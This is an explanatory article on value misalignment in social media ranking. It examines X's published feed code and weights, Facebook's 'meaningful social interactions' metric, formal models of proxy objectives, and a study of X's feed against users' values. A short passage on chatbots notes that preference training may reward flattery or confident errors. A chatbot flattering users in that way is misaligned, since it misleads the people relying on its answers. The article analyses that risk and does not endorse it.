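# Value misalignment in social media feeds, behaviour-predicting language models and chatbots

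## How feeds and chatbots predict what users will do

The main feed of a large social media platform is a recommender system, which is software that selects and orders items such as posts or videos for each user. It picks a few dozen posts out of millions and puts near the top those that a statistical model predicts the user is most likely to respond to. Chatbots compose text instead of selecting it, but their developers also build them from predictions and then adjust them towards answers that people approve of. Both kinds of system work towards something a company can record, which may differ from what the people concerned consider important. Value misalignment means that a system's outputs systematically depart from the values of the people it serves or affects.

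Feeds rely mostly on engagement, which is the record of user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that uses engagement to rank posts, so its "For You" feed is convenient to study. Twitter released a first version in 2023. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, Elon Musk, the owner of X, promised in January 2026 to publish a new release every four weeks. X published a rebuilt system on 20 January and substantial updates on 15 May and 13 August.

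### The steps of a feed

In the documentation for the May version of the code, X (2026) describes what happens when a user requests a feed. The system first fetches the user's recent engagement and the accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidate posts from two sources. A component named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from followed accounts. The retrieval half of a model named Phoenix searches for posts across the whole platform. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another turns each post into a list of the same length, and the search keeps the posts whose lists best match the user's. The search measures each match with the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked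 or muted.

The ranking half of Phoenix then ranks the candidate posts. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released openly. Just as a language model estimates the next word from the words before it, Phoenix uses a sequence of the user's past actions to estimate, for each candidate post, the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, follow its author, mute its author, report it, and so on. The May documentation lists fifteen such actions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions, including some of quantities such as seconds of viewing. The estimates draw on a fairly short history, which Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* put in January at the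 last 128 posts the user had engaged with.

X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system. Engineers no longer specify what makes a post relevant. Phoenix's transformer learns this only from sequences of engagement, so anything it picks up about what users want comes from their behaviour.

A separate step combines the predictions for each post into a ranking score, which determines the order of posts in the feed. According to JOPR's interpretation, the process keeps the 50 highest-scoring posts out of a few thousand candidates. A final check removes posts that are deleted, violent or likely spam, and the user sees 35. Keeping 15 extra posts prevents this check from leaving gaps in the feed.

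A new like or reply then joins the history that Phoenix uses for later predictions, so a change in behaviour soon changes the pool of candidate posts, although the model also holds a more persistent representation of each user. Responses affect other people's feeds too. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian account of the August release, that according to comments in the code, a negative reaction mainly influences recommendations to people who behave similarly, and counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed. If a crowd opens a post from a link in a group chat and reports it, those reports should therefore have much less effect on its ranking.

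### The ranking score and its weights

Phoenix produces many probabilities per post, and a feed needs a single order. X multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

score = Σ (weight of action *i* × predicted probability of action *i*)

Actions such as likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights that push a post down the feed. The model learns the probability of each action from data, but someone at the company has to choose the weights, which are constants in a configuration file.

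The weights that Twitter published in 2023 are out of date, but they make a simple example. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. Ignoring other actions, A scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5, or about 0.12. Post B is less likeable but more provoking, with a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. It scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5, or about 0.42. B therefore ranks well above A, although the user is more than twice as likely to like or reply to A.

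*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives a different figure for 2023, with a reply counting as much as 27 retweets instead of 13.5. The most likely explanation is that the two figures come from different versions of the weights, since Landian News reported that Twitter had replaced the original ones on GitHub.

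The current weights are public as well, though only since August. Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again*, written about an earlier release of the rebuilt system, could not give the exact ratio between one action and another. On 13 August 2026 X added the working configuration to its repository, which sits on GitHub under the name xai-org. Antipov and JOPR give matching values for the main actions:

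| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sharing by copied link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Each weight in X's code multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. Some readers missed this, divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day to correct them. The size of a weight also depends on how rare the action is. X says a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so a small weight on reports would have no visible effect. At that ratio, even with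 a weight of −234, the average report term is less than half the size of the average like term. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) points to a comment in the source file explaining that the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens. Readers therefore cannot infer the company's priorities from the weights alone. For example, the weight of 20 for a copied link combines an estimate of importance with a correction for rarity, and the file does not separate the two.

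With the August weights, post A scores 0.075 and post B scores 0.16, so B still ranks higher, but by a factor of about two instead of three and a half. Adding a third prediction, a one in two thousand chance that this viewer reports B, lowers B's score by 0.117 to 0.043, and A moves ahead. The ranking can therefore depend on a very small probability of something most users rarely do.

X then adjusts the sum. It multiplies the score of most posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. When one author has several posts, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and none keeps less than 25%. X may also move one post from a small account up to around position 15 or 16, which gives unknown authors some exposure, and it spreads out similar posts. If the user and the author follow each other, the weight of a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20, so post B would score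 0.61 if it came from such a friend, before accounting for any risk of a report. JOPR observes that this rule favours friends whose posts the model predicts the user will reply to, and does little for other friends.

Outsiders cannot reproduce the feed from the published weights alone. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, on the ground that spammers would exploit them. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the repository, notes that the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model are also absent. X did supply code for training a model, and according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), the company says outside researchers trained and ran the scoring system themselves.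 However, the data supplied for such experiments is synthetic. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, discussing the 2023 release, argued that data matters much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same records of behaviour will act more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets. An outsider can now calculate a score from assumed probabilities, as above, but cannot find out which probabilities X assigns to a real post and a real viewer.

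### How a chatbot comes to give the answers people prefer

A chatbot begins as a language model. Its developer trains a transformer on a very large body of text to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, from those before it. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, and some researchers use such models to simulate the people whose words or choices they want to predict. A model at this stage is a poor assistant, because it may well continue a question with another question. The developer therefore trains it further on human judgements. People write examples of good answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred answers, often using a reward model that has learned from these comparisons to score answers. Some of the judgements come from paid raters and some from users who press a thumbs-up button. A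 feed makes a new prediction about one person at each request, whereas a chatbot's answers to a new user mostly reflect the preferences of many earlier judges. But a thumbs-up and a like both record a reaction at the moment of reading, and people may react warmly to flattery or to a confident error.

### Whose values

Values here are what people would say, if asked, is important to them across situations. Click logs do not record values directly, so companies and researchers have to infer them from revealed and stated preferences. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does. For example, a user who watches cooking videos every evening reveals a preference for them. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. The two can conflict, as when the same user says they would like to see fewer cooking videos. They can also overlap, since pressing "not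 interested" is both a recorded action and a report of what the user wants. X's feed also has a place for asking users directly, with a survey, when there is one, appearing at position 12.

Anyone who calls a system misaligned also has to specify whose values it fails. For example, a user might see a post at midnight that ridicules a schoolteacher in their town, and spend an hour arguing in the comments. The user wants to reply in the moment, but on reflection the next morning may wish the feed had shown something else, or nothing. The teacher also has an interest, and may not use the platform at all. Society has a stake in how people argue in public and whether they end up believing what is true. By showing the post, the feed served the user's immediate desire, but it may have failed the user's considered preference, the teacher and society.

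X's code already contains answers to this question, though its engineers might not describe them that way. Every term in the weighted sum concerns an action by the viewer, so the teacher's interests affect the score only if the viewer is likely to object on the teacher's behalf. Other parts of the code take other people's interests into account. The boost for small accounts benefits authors. The rules on spam, abuse and violent images protect third parties as well as viewers, and one filter applies a society's judgement by removing certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian electoral law. Some of these rules also depend on whom the user chooses to follow. JOPR found 26 visibility checks that apply only when the viewer doesn't follow the author, so X can drop a post from one person's feed and show it to a follower.

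Neither a user's reflective judgement nor their midnight impulse can be assumed to show what they really value. People sometimes report the tastes they would like to have, and an evening of comedy may do someone more good than the documentary they told a survey they wanted. But treating every click as an expression of values ignores the possibility that users regret some of their clicks.

### Predicting badly and predicting well for the wrong end

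A feed can put the wrong post on top for two different reasons. Suppose the model gives post B a 3% chance of a reply when the true chance is 0.3%. With the August weights, B should have scored 0.025 but scored 0.16, so it wrongly displaced post A. More data or a better model would correct this. Now suppose the 3% is right, but the user would reply out of irritation and, if asked, would say they want fewer posts like this. The feed is then ordering posts by something other than what the user values, and a more accurate model would find such posts for them more reliably.

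A complaint concerns value misalignment, rather than prediction error, only if it would remain even with perfect predictions. In that case, engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable target that a company optimises in place of what it wants. Changing the weights can sometimes help. X, for example, gives extra credit for replies between mutual follows, which treats those replies as worth more than others. But if two posts have the same probabilities for every action, and the same relation between author and viewer, no choice of weights will separate the one the user is glad to have seen from the one they regret seeing.

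Musk's October 2026 announcement shows how easily an improvement of the first kind can be mistaken for one of the second. He described a ranking model that better predicts how long users will view a post, and a retrieval model that looks for posts they will read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* noted that X had not disclosed how much influence the new models would have compared with the existing signals. The article also noted that provocative claims and heated arguments can hold a reader's attention, as useful explanations can.

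## Why engagement is an imperfect measure of value

Engagement does tell a platform something about what users value, since people often like, share and reread things that matter to them. Critics of engagement ranking can accept this and still object to it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Feeds rank posts mainly by predicted engagement.
2. For some posts, engagement and value diverge.
3. A score built from engagement rewards a post equally whether people respond because they value it or for some other reason.
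4. Stronger optimisation can therefore make a feed worse by its users' own standards.

### How well the premises hold

Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. But engagement is rarely the whole formula, which often has hundreds of other terms. Most platforms give substantial weight to quality scores, which rate a post independently of the viewer, for example as spam or clickbait. Companies also set goals at several levels. For example, a formula may include the predicted chance of a click, while the company judges its success by how many people use the platform each day.

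There is good evidence that engagement and value diverge for some posts, though much of it is indirect. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows get more engagement on average, even from people who later say they dislike them. Correlations in platform data are harder to interpret. A feed that selects posts for either engagement or quality shows few posts that lack both, so the two can be negatively correlated among the posts it shows even if they are unrelated among all the posts it could have shown.

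An experiment avoids this problem. In work summarised in ProMarket, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, McCrosky, Stalinski and a co-author recruited 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube to install a browser extension. For six weeks in 2022, it hid rude or hostile posts and comments from a randomly chosen group, who spent about 9% less time per day on Facebook. These users might have missed something they enjoyed, so the team ran a second experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The team also measured welfare by asking participants how much money they would want for reading similar posts in a later task. Some toxic posts lowered welfare, but the overall effect was mixed, so engagement and value diverged for only some of the toxic posts.

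When engagement and value diverge, predicting engagement more accurately makes a feed worse only if the highest-scoring posts are ones that irritate or tempt users rather than ones they value. Suppose a feed has 35 places, and the candidates include 50 posts the user would value, each with a 3% chance of drawing a reply, and 50 that would only irritate them, each with a 4% chance. A crude model that cannot tell 3% from 4% fills the feed with 17 or 18 of each. A precise model fills it with irritating posts. If the percentages were swapped, the precise model would show only posts the user values.

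Internal Facebook research from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that engagement-based ranking can promote posts users don't value. Users rated the 1–2% of posts with the widest reach as good for the world less often than average, and as bad for the world more often. However, the survey asked whether posts were good or bad for the world, not whether respondents wanted to see them, and ranking is not the only thing that determines a post's reach.

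### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out when longer sessions are good for users. They assume a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest who emptied it was hoping the host would take it away.

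Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the post on the screen, and if the post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective self chooses whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's judgement as the user's real preference. Four quantities determine the result:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
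- *W* is the value of what the user could do elsewhere in the same time.
- *q* is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self remains interested.
- *p* is the probability that a post tempts the impulsive self to continue, which the paper calls moreishness.

While the reflective self is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the user goes on scrolling for as long as posts remain tempting. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, and each costs the user *W*, because the time had a better use. Adding the two parts together gives:

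session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If posts are worth more than the alternative, raising *q* lengthens the session and increases welfare. Raising *p* also lengthens the session but reduces welfare. Two feeds can therefore hold users for the same length of time and have opposite effects on welfare. In the following example, *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1.

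| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that interest survives each post (*q*) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a post tempts the user onwards (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Posts seen while interested | 10 | 2 |
| Posts seen after interest has ended | 1 | 9 |
| Session length | 11 | 11 |
| Welfare | 10 × 0.5 − 1 = +4 | 2 × 0.5 − 9 = −8 |

A platform that records only average session length would rate these feeds as equally good.

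In the model, the reflective self also decides whether to open the app and correctly foresees the average outcome, so it would never start a session on feed B, which is worth −8. The user of feed B must have misjudged it or arrived without making that decision, for example through a video that a friend sent. For users with accurate foresight, welfare cannot fall below zero. With no temptation, a user of feed A sees 10 posts and has a welfare of +5. If the platform raises *p* and changes nothing else, sessions lengthen and welfare falls, until at *p* = 5/6 the user sees 15 posts and gains nothing. With slightly more temptation, the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only temptation, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare.

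Some temptation can benefit users, because tempting posts may also be better. Suppose the value of a post in this feed rises with temptation, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. Welfare then peaks at *p* = 0.5, where the user sees 11 posts and gains 6, more than with no temptation. Engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 0.9, where the user sees between 18 and 19 posts and again gains nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a general result. If the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available content, then either it is more tempting, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per post, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If no content is very tempting and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement produces nearly the best possible welfare for users. Whether engagement ranking harms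 users therefore depends on the content available on a particular platform, which cannot be determined from the model. The model also treats users' tastes as fixed, although a feed may change them.

### What a ranking score leaves out

A proxy can also fail by omitting something people care about. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, list 32 values relevant to recommender systems, including entertainment, mental health, accuracy, privacy and tolerance, and no ranking score measures them all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens to the values a score leaves out. They make these assumptions:

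- People care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- The proxy increases with some of these attributes and does not depend on the others.
- The attributes compete for a limited resource, such as users' attention.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The system pushes the proxy as high as the limit allows, and the world settles into a final state.

Under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and achieve a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising.

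The paper's example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall value is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and a chronological feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Optimisation helps at first, and the total reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14, lower than at the start.

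People are not necessarily worse off when an omitted attribute reaches its minimum. If the feed had started with 3 of each attribute, a total of 12, the same end point would have been an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the result "may not even be suboptimal". They need two further conditions to guarantee that optimisation eventually does harm. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, as when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains.

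Real feeds meet these assumptions only partly. A feed has limited space, so posts compete for places. But one post can be both popular and informative, and rules against spam or violent images keep some of the values the proxy omits from falling to their minimum. Companies can also revise the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revisions can keep improving overall value if the system wastes no resources, the proxy always includes the attributes that matter most at the time, and the designers act before the feed has changed much. These conditions are hard to meet for a company that cannot measure some of the attributes.

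### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook replaced its proxy with one it considered closer to what users value. Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would help people interact with friends and family, citing research that passive viewing was worse for well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, said the system would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about and rank them higher.

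*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second motive, based on internal documents reviewed by the Wall Street Journal. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and Facebook feared that users might eventually leave.

The new measure, meaningful social interactions (MSI), gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Facebook multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to KEYT, a local television station that described an internal note on the measure, the weights came partly from experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments. Facebook used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write.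 By this account, the points reflected how well a response encouraged people to keep posting rather than how much readers gained from the exchange.

The five points for emoji reactions attracted particular criticism because one of the emojis was an angry face. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook had valued reactions at five times a like since 2017. The Cato Institute objects that "love" had the same weight and that users chose it about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". This is a good answer to the charge that Facebook singled out anger for promotion, but 100 angry reactions to one post still counted as much as 500 likes on another.

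Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that the change had largely worked as a business decision. Time spent fell, as the company had expected, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But data scientists at the company concluded that the heavy weight on reshares amplified angry voices, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

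Publishers and political parties adapted to the new formula. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to produce bad content or see their work perform poorly. According to Facebook's researchers, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative because of the change. BuzzFeed and the party had their own interests, and BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%. Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, cautioned that divisive topics might have become more prominent even without the new formula. Still, BuzzFeed and the party described changes in their own output, and they gained nothing by admitting that their posts had become worse.

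The evidence from users is mixed. In repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had become worse. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment from the same year in which MSI ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%, compared with a group that kept the old ranking. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. Comparing the groups isolates the effect of ranking on viewers better than repeated surveys do, because other things also change between surveys. But it misses much of any harm from publishers writing angrier posts, since those posts can appear in both groups' feeds.

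*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) offers a formal explanation for failures of this type. In its example, an agent can reach a very valuable goal only occasionally, and must spend a long time in an ordinary state after each success. The designer mistakenly rewards an intermediate step that has no value in itself, giving it one-twentieth of the reward for the goal. The agent then earns a higher average reward by staying at that step than by pursuing the goal. Comments may have played a similar role at Facebook. They can help people build friendships, but a system rewarded for comments can also earn that reward from arguments between strangers.

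Facebook's staff proposed several corrections, including removing "downstream MSI", which boosted a post if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it. Facebook removed it for civic and health content in spring 2020, after early tests had reduced the spread of false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader change but would not launch it if it involved a material trade-off with MSI, so the metric itself limited how far it could be corrected.

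In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less emphasis to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics such as politics. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* adds that the company eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, after research linked that reaction to misinformation and low-quality news.

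### The case for trusting what users do

The strongest defence of engagement ranking rests on revealed preference. People give up time to watch a video but almost nothing to answer a survey, so what they watch may be better evidence of what they value. Surveys on feeds also have practical problems. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said that answers below four on a five-point scale are hard to obtain, and that small changes in wording can produce significantly different answers. Personalisation based on behaviour can also make people measurably better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, which found that personalised rankings produced substantial but uneven welfare gains compared with a single bestseller-based ranking.

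This defence is convincing where users choose deliberately and can judge what they will get. It is much weaker for the next post in a continuous scroll, where users act most on impulse. Choices can also conflict. In the toxicity experiment, people opened comment threads more often when posts were hostile, yet some of those posts made them want more money to read similar ones. Revealed preference gives no reason to treat their clicks as better evidence of value than the payment they wanted. Cunningham and colleagues report that bookmarks, follows and other actions that show clear intent tend to predict long-term use better than quick reactions. This supports giving those actions more weight, but doing so means accepting that some behaviour is better evidence of value than other behaviour.

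Defenders can also reply that platforms already ask users what they want. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual posts, and several trained models to predict how users they had not surveyed would answer. Facebook found that ranking political content partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question reduced views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test. So at least some feeds use more than engagement. But the predictions are often weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Platforms that use surveys may also give them little weight when they conflict with engagement.

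Even a small number of survey answers can help a platform decide how far to trust its engagement data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. In their model, feed A's users would report higher welfare after longer sessions, except among the very shortest sessions, while feed B's users would report lower welfare the longer they stayed. A platform could therefore distinguish the two feeds even if their average session length were the same. Suggesting breaks offers a similar test, since a user who leaves as soon as a break appears was probably staying because of temptation.

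The most important reply concerns retention, meaning whether users keep returning. People may scroll past the point of enjoyment tonight but decide tomorrow not to open the app. An employee explaining MSI in a Facebook training video argued that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Cunningham and colleagues report two cases that support this argument. YouTube lowered the ranking of sensational, tabloid-style videos and lost 0.5% of watch time after three weeks, but after three months watch time had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality scores from the feeds of a random group of users, which mainly affected clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

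These cases also show that companies correct mistakes slowly when they rely on retention. Tests before a launch typically run for one or two weeks, and in both cases a test that short would probably have favoured the worse feed. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) notes that return visits are sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any recommendation. The paper looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting increase in use among people who had rarely visited. Once the analysis accounted for how many posts users had seen, the association with increased use reversed for several superficial signals but stayed positive for saving posts and engaging deeply with varied content. A company that relies on the wrong early signals may therefore believe it is improving retention when it is not.

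Retention is also a low standard. Users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model return as long as they expect any net gain, so in the earlier example they would stay while the platform reduced their welfare from 5 almost to zero. They would leave sooner if they had a better alternative, but a platform that holds most of a person's friends may have few rivals. Users who underestimate how long they will scroll can keep returning even when the platform leaves them worse off. Retention also does not protect people who do not use the platform, such as the schoolteacher ridiculed in a midnight post, because they cannot leave it.

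## How far feeds depart from what users say they value

Outside researchers rarely see platforms' surveys, but they can survey users and record what those users' feeds contain. They also need a baseline, because a feed partly reflects whom the user chose to follow. Amplification is the extra exposure a ranking system gives content relative to a baseline, such as a chronological feed of recent posts from followed accounts.

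### Users' values and the posts X promotes

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the values of 715 US users of X with the values expressed in the posts X promoted to them. The researchers recruited the users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their For You feed and their Following feed, which holds posts from accounts they follow.

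To find out what users valued, the team relied on a theory of basic human values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It distinguishes 19 values and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motivations and values on opposite sides are in tension, as *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* explains. Someone who cares a great deal about tradition, for example, will tend to care less about independence. The values fall into four clusters:

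| Cluster | Examples | Amplification coefficient on X |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Tradition, rule conformity, security of society | +0.133 |
| Openness to change | Independent thought and action | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, tolerance, preservation of nature | −0.054 |

"Conservation" here means preserving the social order, while protecting nature belongs to self-transcendence.

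To estimate the coefficients, Epstein and colleagues first labelled the values each post expresses, using a language model they had fine-tuned on human annotations. They treated the posts in a user's Following feed as the pool the algorithm could choose from, and used a regression to estimate how the values in a post relate to its promotion into the For You feed. A positive coefficient means that posts expressing a value tended to be promoted more than other posts from followed accounts. Many posts express several related values, so the main regression combined the 19 labels into four composite measures, which keep about 90% of the variation. The team then converted the results back into a coefficient for each value, such as 0.023 for rule conformity and −0.012 for caring.

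The last step was to check whether X promoted the values its users held. For each user, the team compared the order of the 19 values in the user's own answers with their order by amplification, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is 19 and *d* is the number of places between a value's position in one ranking and its position in the other. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. The team made the same comparison for the posts in the Following feed, for users' own engagement, and for the values users believed the algorithm amplified. The averages were:

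| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Amplification by X | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Amplification as users perceived it | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Amplification by X, replication study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

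People mostly follow accounts that post in line with their values, but the algorithm tends to promote the posts from those accounts that fit less well. The average correlation between users' values and amplification was −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132).

The effect is small, however. If two rankings of 19 values are unrelated, a value's two positions typically differ by about 7.7 places (root mean square). At a correlation of −0.15 the difference is about 8.3 places, and at the 0.30 for followed accounts it is about 6.5. The negative correlation also describes which way the algorithm's selection tilts the feed, not the feed's overall content. If the followed accounts match the user's values well, the feed could still match them fairly well despite a slight tilt away. The estimate covers only posts from followed accounts, although the For You feed also contains posts from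 strangers.

The difference between the parties is clearer than the result for Republicans alone. In a preregistered replication, amplification was again negatively correlated with Democrats' values, but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. X's algorithm may therefore have been misaligned for Democrats and roughly neutral for Republicans. This difference could arise even if X treated both groups the same way. Epstein and colleagues describe one amplification coefficient per value. If the same coefficients apply to all users, an algorithm that promotes posts about tradition and rules will better suit whichever party cares more about them.

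### Do replies pull the feed away from users' values?

To look for an explanation, Epstein and colleagues examined what users did in the 24 hours after installing the extension. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and those that Democrats replied to conflicted slightly with their values on average. This is plausible, since people often reply in order to object.

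Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but under Twitter's 2023 weights a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If a user's other engagements were all likes, replies would have contributed about two-thirds of the total score. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this weighting can start a feedback loop in which a user replies angrily to a post, the model predicts more replies to similar posts and ranks those posts higher, and the user has more opportunities to reply angrily. Democrats would be more exposed to this loop if they see more posts they object to, or if they are more inclined to argue with them. Epstein told 404 Media that he could not yet say which explanation was correct (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

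The evidence for this loop is much weaker than the evidence for the misalignment. The team had value labels for only 961 engagements, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the figures for replies are based on about 65 replies, split between two parties. The 27-fold weight dates from 2023, and X may have changed it by autumn 2024.

The toxicity experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues is a further reason for caution. Its browser extension hid toxic posts, so users could not respond to them, and a feed that adapted quickly to their behaviour should have offered them fewer. Yet ProMarket reports that over the six weeks the platforms kept trying to show these users as much toxic content as they showed the comparison group. The platforms' algorithms were different in 2022, a toxic post need not conflict with a user's values, and a missing reply may influence a model less than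 an angry one. Even so, a strong personal feedback loop should have reduced the toxic content at least slightly.

Another possibility is that the algorithm favours posts that are popular across X. Epstein and colleagues also counted all the likes, reposts and replies that posts received there, and the values in the most popular posts were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'. Favouring those posts would therefore make the feed depart further from Democrats' values than from Republicans', even if Democrats never replied to anything.

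Some accounts for a general audience are more confident than the paper. In an article that Fast Company Middle East republished as *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the research team called the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun". In the paper, they say only that their findings are consistent with this explanation and that it still needs a causal test with more data. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study found the opposite for likes and reposts, which make up more than 90% of engagement.

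### X's reply

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in August 2026 that the finding was out of date. He agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts written to provoke anger) and that angry replies had led people to see more of it. But 404 Media quotes him as saying that in July X had given the predictor "a 15x boost if it’s a friend’s post", and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

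X changed its algorithm to make posts more visible to mutual follows. Bier, then still at the company, announced the change on 13 July and called it a small tweak, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). He said the reply section had come to feel like a battleground between strangers. Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* noted that X had not disclosed how strong the boost was or how it would measure success.

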